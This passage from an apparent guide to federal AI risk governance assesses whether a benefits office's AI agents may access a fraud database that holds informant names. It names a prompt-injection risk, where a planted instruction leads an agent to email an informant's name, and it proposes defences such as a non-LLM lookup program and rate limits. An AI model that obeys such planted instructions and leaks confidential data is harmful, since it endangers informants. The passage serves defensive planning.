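- The official who accepts the risk then signs it. M-25-21 encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the results of the use.

The Chief AI Officer doesn't have to approve the change but must track the new high-impact use. The model tier requires no approval. The agent scores matter only for setting the office's internal level, which is already high for the original agent and would rise to high for the case agent's other work.

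They should refuse the request for the original agent, because a planted instruction could make it email an informant's name to a stranger. The case agent is safer if it has lost its open web access and free use of email, but it could still copy a name into a case note. Every caseworker with access to the file and the fraud unit's agent could then read the name. The office would have to rate the case notes and the system that stores them high for confidentiality too.

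The office could avoid most of this by giving the case agent an answer instead of access to the database. A small program without a language model would take a claimant number, search the investigations, and return either "proceed" or "refer to staff". That answer is a new type of information, and moderate confidentiality seems right for it, since a leak might warn a suspect but wouldn't name an informant. The case agent could then stay at moderate, though the program would need the high baseline.

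An attacker could still build a list of suspects by searching for every claimant. With a limit of 50 searches a day, checking all 200,000 claimants would take 4,000 days, or about 11 years. The program should also reject any search that doesn't match an open payment proposal, and the case agent must not be able to create proposals just to search for a name.

If the office had connected the agent directly to the database and later withdrew access, the agent's level shouldn't fall the same day. Names from the database might remain in case notes, logs and the agent's saved memory. The confidentiality rating should stay high until the office has found and removed the copies the agent can still read.
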